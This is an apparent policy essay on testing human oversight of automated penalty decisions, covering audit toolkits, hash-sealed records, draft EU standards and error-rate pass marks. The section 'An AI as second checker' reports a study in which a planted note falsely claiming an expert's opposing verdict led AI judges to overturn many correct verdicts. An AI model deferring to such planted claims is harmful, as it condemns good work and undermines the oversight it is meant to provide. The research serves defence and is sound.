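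Outsiders tend to learn of failures late, often from the organisation itself. Bank of Scotland reported its own breach to OFSI. The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating the Australian cancellations after the department told his office about them and a welfare group complained. He then obtained the internal emails that explained the mistake and concluded that both agencies had acted contrary to law, but he could only recommend remedies. In August 2025 he urged the department to issue the digital protections Parliament provided for in 2022, and fourteen months later they were still in draft.

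Courts can force an agency to act, but only after somebody sues. Robodebt collapsed when the government conceded Deanna Amato's case, more than two years after a tribunal member first rejected its method. Courts mostly examine whether particular decisions were lawful, which reveals little about how often reviewers catch errors.

It would make sense to divide the work so that the organisation being tested has no say in how hard the test is. A regulator or ombudsman could write the seeded files, keep the answers and choose which closed cases a second person decides again, while the organisation puts the files in its queue.

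### What an inspector asks for

The ICO's audit toolkit is a good example of what an inspector may want to see. Besides an override log and a written test plan, it expects evidence that:

- reviewers have a manageable caseload and enough time for each case;
- they have suitable qualifications and training;
- they are independent and can influence senior decisions, with reporting lines to match in their job descriptions;
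- senior managers receive the test results;
- any outside firm that does the reviewing does it at the right stage and as instructed.

Some aspects of human control are easy to check. An inspector can divide a bank's staff hours by its number of alerts to find the average time per alert, then assess what a reviewer can do in 126 seconds. An organisation chart will show whether a benefits official reports to the manager responsible for the savings target.

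The test plan has a weakness, however, because its target accuracy and tolerance apply to the system's outputs, as measured by human reviewers. In an office where officials approve everything unread, the software would appear to be 100% accurate. The toolkit does suggest testing the review process on a sample of decisions, but its most direct test of a reviewer, mystery shopping, is optional. Langer and colleagues expect compliance testing for human oversight to range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. The toolkit is closer to a checklist, so an inspector who uses it should also ask for the catch rate and false override rate.

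### Records that nobody can change unnoticed

An inspector also needs to know that nobody rewrote the records after a complaint. A method for this comes from arms control. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, asked how a state could prove that a person had ordered an attack. They thought it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon has no autonomous mode, since that might take only a change of software. They therefore proposed keeping evidence of each attack:

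1. The operator's console records what it displayed, the commands it received, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. Physical keys identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are publicly known, stores a hash of this record and the time of the command. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the code.
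3. The state keeps the record itself. Inspectors collect only the hashes and times.
4. If an attack looks suspicious, the state produces the record and the inspectors calculate its hash again. If the two hashes differ, somebody has altered the record.
5. A second glass box, on the weapon, logs when it fired and the code it received from the console. The command must have come first.

A benefits office could seal its case records in the same way and send each hash to an ombudsman as soon as an official decides the case. The ombudsman would hold no personal data. The office should add a long random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short record and check the guess against the hash.

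Sealing the office's records cannot reveal a record that was never made, so the payment system could keep a second log, its own sealed list of benefit cuts. Each cut should follow a sealed decision to make it. In Australia, comparing cuts with decisions would have exposed the unlawful cancellations, which no official had decided to make.

Together, the logs could prove that someone using a particular official's key confirmed a penalty at 10:42, eight seconds after opening the file, and what was on the screen at the time. Gubrud and Altmann admit that proving which person gave a command is difficult, and in an office a colleague could borrow the key. The logs also can't prove that the official read the screen or thought about it. If a summary was wrong when the software sealed it, the sealed record will contain the same error.

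### Standards still in draft

Inspectors may eventually use technical standards to decide what to test. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but only once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Before citing it, the Commission must verify that the standard satisfies those requirements, as the European Ombudsman pointed out in an inquiry into AI standards.

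The standard on human oversight has not reached that stage. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and took public comments until 7 October. A companion draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a faster procedure, which lets the European standards bodies skip the final formal vote if the comment round goes well.

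DIN has published the draft's table of contents, which lists clauses on overload, testing for automation bias, and how a person can disregard, override or reverse an output. A clause on keeping reviewers independent appears only under remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so it would not cover officials who review benefit penalties.

A standard for suppliers also can't remove every cause of automation bias, since a software company doesn't set the deadlines of the office that uses its product. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to make overseers aware of it will be hard to enforce.

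Meanwhile, organisations have to rely on interim guidance, such as the guideline on human oversight from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025). *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until late 2027 only contracts might settle whether the human fallback is real. But data protection law already raises that question, as it did for Uber in Amsterdam. Contracts could still help, for instance if an authority refused to pay for fraud software until its own officials had passed a seeded test with it.

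### Choosing a pass mark

One possible minimum is that the reviewers should do less harm than the software would do without them. As before, *e* is the error rate, *H* the catch rate and *F* the false override rate. Let *L* be the harm of imposing a wrong penalty and *K* the harm of dropping a correct one. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, reviewers improve matters if

*eHL* > (1 − *e*)*FK*

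The two offices described earlier each have 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000. If dropping a correct penalty causes one unit of harm and imposing a wrong one causes five, the software alone causes 250 units. Office A misses 10 wrong penalties and drops 10 correct ones, causing 60 units. Office B, where officials reject recommendations at random, fails because it causes 285 units, more than the software alone.

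This is a very low bar, since reviewers who wrongly reject 2% of correct recommendations would pass by catching 8% of the wrong ones. A second pass mark could limit the harm that remains. If at most a share *m* of recommendations may end in a wrong penalty, the catch rate must be at least 1 − *m*/*e*. With a limit of 1%, the required rate depends heavily on the software:

| Wrong recommendations | Catch rate needed |
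|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% |

The formula can also be rearranged to show how accurate the software must be. In Allegheny County, hotline staff rejected 43% of the labels that were mandatory only because of the fault. A team that caught the same share of errors could meet the 1% limit only if no more than about 1.75% of the software's recommendations were wrong. If the error rate is higher, telling officials to try harder is unlikely to be enough.

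Because claimants bear the harm, the office should have to show that even the lower end of the 95% interval for its catch rate meets the required rate. To show a catch rate of at least 80% this way with 300 seeded errors, a team would have to catch about 254 of them, or 85%. The ratio of *L* to *K* expresses a political judgement about how much worse it is to penalise an innocent person than to let a guilty one off. A legislature or regulator should set it, since an office with a savings target has a reason to set it too low.

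A single override quota would be much simpler, but it would be too high for accurate software and too low for inaccurate software. Suppose every office had to reject 5% of recommended penalties. If 1% were wrong, officials would have to reject at least 40 correct penalties in every 1,000. If 20% were wrong, they could meet the quota and still miss at least three-quarters of the errors.

### Green's argument

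In Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the objection is to human oversight as a basis for regulation. The argument runs as follows:

1. Governments justify using algorithms on the ground that a person will catch errors and take individual circumstances into account.
2. People cannot reliably do this.
3. The requirement therefore makes flawed systems look safe and shifts blame from the leaders who chose them to the staff who operate them.
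4. So agencies should have to show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works.

The first premise is the least controversial and rests on a survey of 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. None required testing people and the algorithm together before deployment.

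Green supports the second premise with research in which people followed bad advice, rejected good advice and trusted wrong recommendations more when they came with explanations. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Green also cites Bainbridge's argument against asking people to check machines that outperform them.

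The evidence for this premise is mixed. Green acknowledges the encouraging results from Allegheny County, and the later Colorado trial adds to them. But even Allegheny's staff accepted more than half of the false labels, so an agency should, as Green recommends, assume that its oversight does not work until its own tests show otherwise.

On the third premise, Green points to Austria's employment service, which praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing because they kept their discretion, then upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, it needs a better safeguard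 than discretion.

In these examples, institutions defended a system by pointing to the people around it, but they might have kept the system anyway. Australia and Michigan both automated accusations against benefit claimants without promising that an official would check each one, so governments don't always need to promise human review. The point about blame is stronger, because a reviewer in name only can easily become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

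Green's remedy begins with whether to use an algorithm at all. The more discretion a decision needs, and the less trustworthy the algorithm is, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. Comparing passport numbers needs little discretion, so good software could do most of it. Deciding whether to cancel a job seeker's income needs a lot, so an official should decide, with an algorithm involved only if research shows that it helps. The agency would test how people work with the algorithm, first with lay people in a laboratory and then with its own staff, and publish a report for approval by the public or an elected body. It would keep monitoring the system after launch.

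The monitoring is essential because a laboratory test cannot fully reproduce a bank's daily queue, in which true matches are rare. Human control is harder to prove for discretionary decisions, because an agency can test whether officials respond to the relevant facts but not whether they reach a single right answer. Green warns that good oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose. That is a reason to debate the system's purpose separately, but it doesn't make wrongful penalties more acceptable in the meantime.

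### Institutions built on distrust

Laux, who also co-wrote the analysis of gates and switches described earlier, agrees that agencies should justify their oversight with evidence. He adds that regulators should design oversight on the assumption that overseers, including auditors, may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Democracies similarly use elections, courts and the separation of powers to guard against office-holders who may fail, and this is partly why people can trust the system.

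Laux's six principles are justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability through complaints and courts, and transparency. For example, an agency could change its auditor every few years, so that no audit firm depends on pleasing the agency, and have several people decide a contested penalty. The principles can conflict, since a new auditor is more independent but knows less about the system. Groups can also share or amplify a mistake, and Laux considers two people too few to gain much from combining their judgements.

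### An AI as second checker

An AI model could check every case for much less than the cost of a second official. It would not count as human involvement, but it could flag penalties for a person to review. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found that such checkers have a weakness much like automation bias. They gave four AI judges tools to verify whether another AI had completed a task, such as moving 200 rows of data to a new database. They then added a note falsely claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

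The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had otherwise got right. Even a hesitant remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%. The two Claude models usually gathered the right evidence and stated the correct conclusion, then deferred to the note. On four of the five sets of tasks, the judges were more easily led to condemn good work than to approve bad work. That is worrying for sanctions, where the note would be a recommendation to penalise someone.

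In the model that Brown and colleagues tested most, a one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5% of correct verdicts, and helpful corrections from 30% to 12% of wrong ones. If a checker is right in 90 of 100 cases by itself and a note contradicts it every time, it would lose about 16 correct verdicts and gain 3 without the warning. With the warning, it would lose 4 or 5 and gain 1.

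The tasks involved software, databases and web searches, so the rates may differ for benefit files. More capable models have since appeared, but in this test the more capable judges were no less susceptible. An AI checker, like a human second reviewer, would be safer to use if it saw the original records but not the recommendation or the official's decision. An office can run thousands of seeded cases through the checker overnight, which it can't do with an official, and should do so before relying on the checker and after every update.

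### After a failed test

Before running a test, an office should decide what a failure will trigger. Australia's department took nearly ten months after the first legal warning to stop its cancellations, partly because nobody had decided in advance how much doubt would justify stopping them.

If the reviewers fall below the pass mark, the first step is usually to suspend the penalties while payments continue. The ICO's toolkit suggests preparing a fallback, such as partly or fully manual review, and agreeing how long it will last while developers fix the system. The fallback needs enough staff who can decide a case without the system's recommendation. A bank cannot suspend sanctions screening, but it can stop its software from closing alerts, or withdraw an agent's summaries and have reviewers read the original records.

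What to redesign depends on which errors got through. If officials miss one kind of error, the cause may be a confusing rule or a document hidden three clicks away. If they miss all kinds, they may have too little time or too little reason to care. If the software makes more errors than any realistic team could catch, the office has to fix or replace the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advised the Australian department not to resume cancellations until it had corrected the errors and had systems in place to keep future cancellations lawful. An office whose reviewers fail a test should also have to pass a new one before it restarts.

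The office also has to deal with past cases. If it receives 1,000 recommendations a month, 50 of them wrong, and its officials catch 10% of the errors, then 45 wrong penalties take effect each month. If the team last passed a test six months ago, the roughly 6,000 cases since then may include 270 wrong penalties. At half an hour each, ten people could decide all the cases again in under nine weeks. A sealed record of which software version handled each case would let them start with the cases most likely to be wrong. The Ombudsman suggested planning for large-scale remedies that don't depend on examining every case separately. If the records are too incomplete to settle a case, the office should give the claimant the benefit of the doubt, since it failed to keep the evidence.

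A failed test may also change the legal status of the decisions. If the test shows that officials approved penalties without considering the files, the office should treat those penalties as solely automated. In the UK, the safeguards for such decisions would apply, and someone other than the officials who failed the test should carry out the human intervention. In the EU, even the correct penalties would have breached the GDPR unless an Article 22 exception applied.
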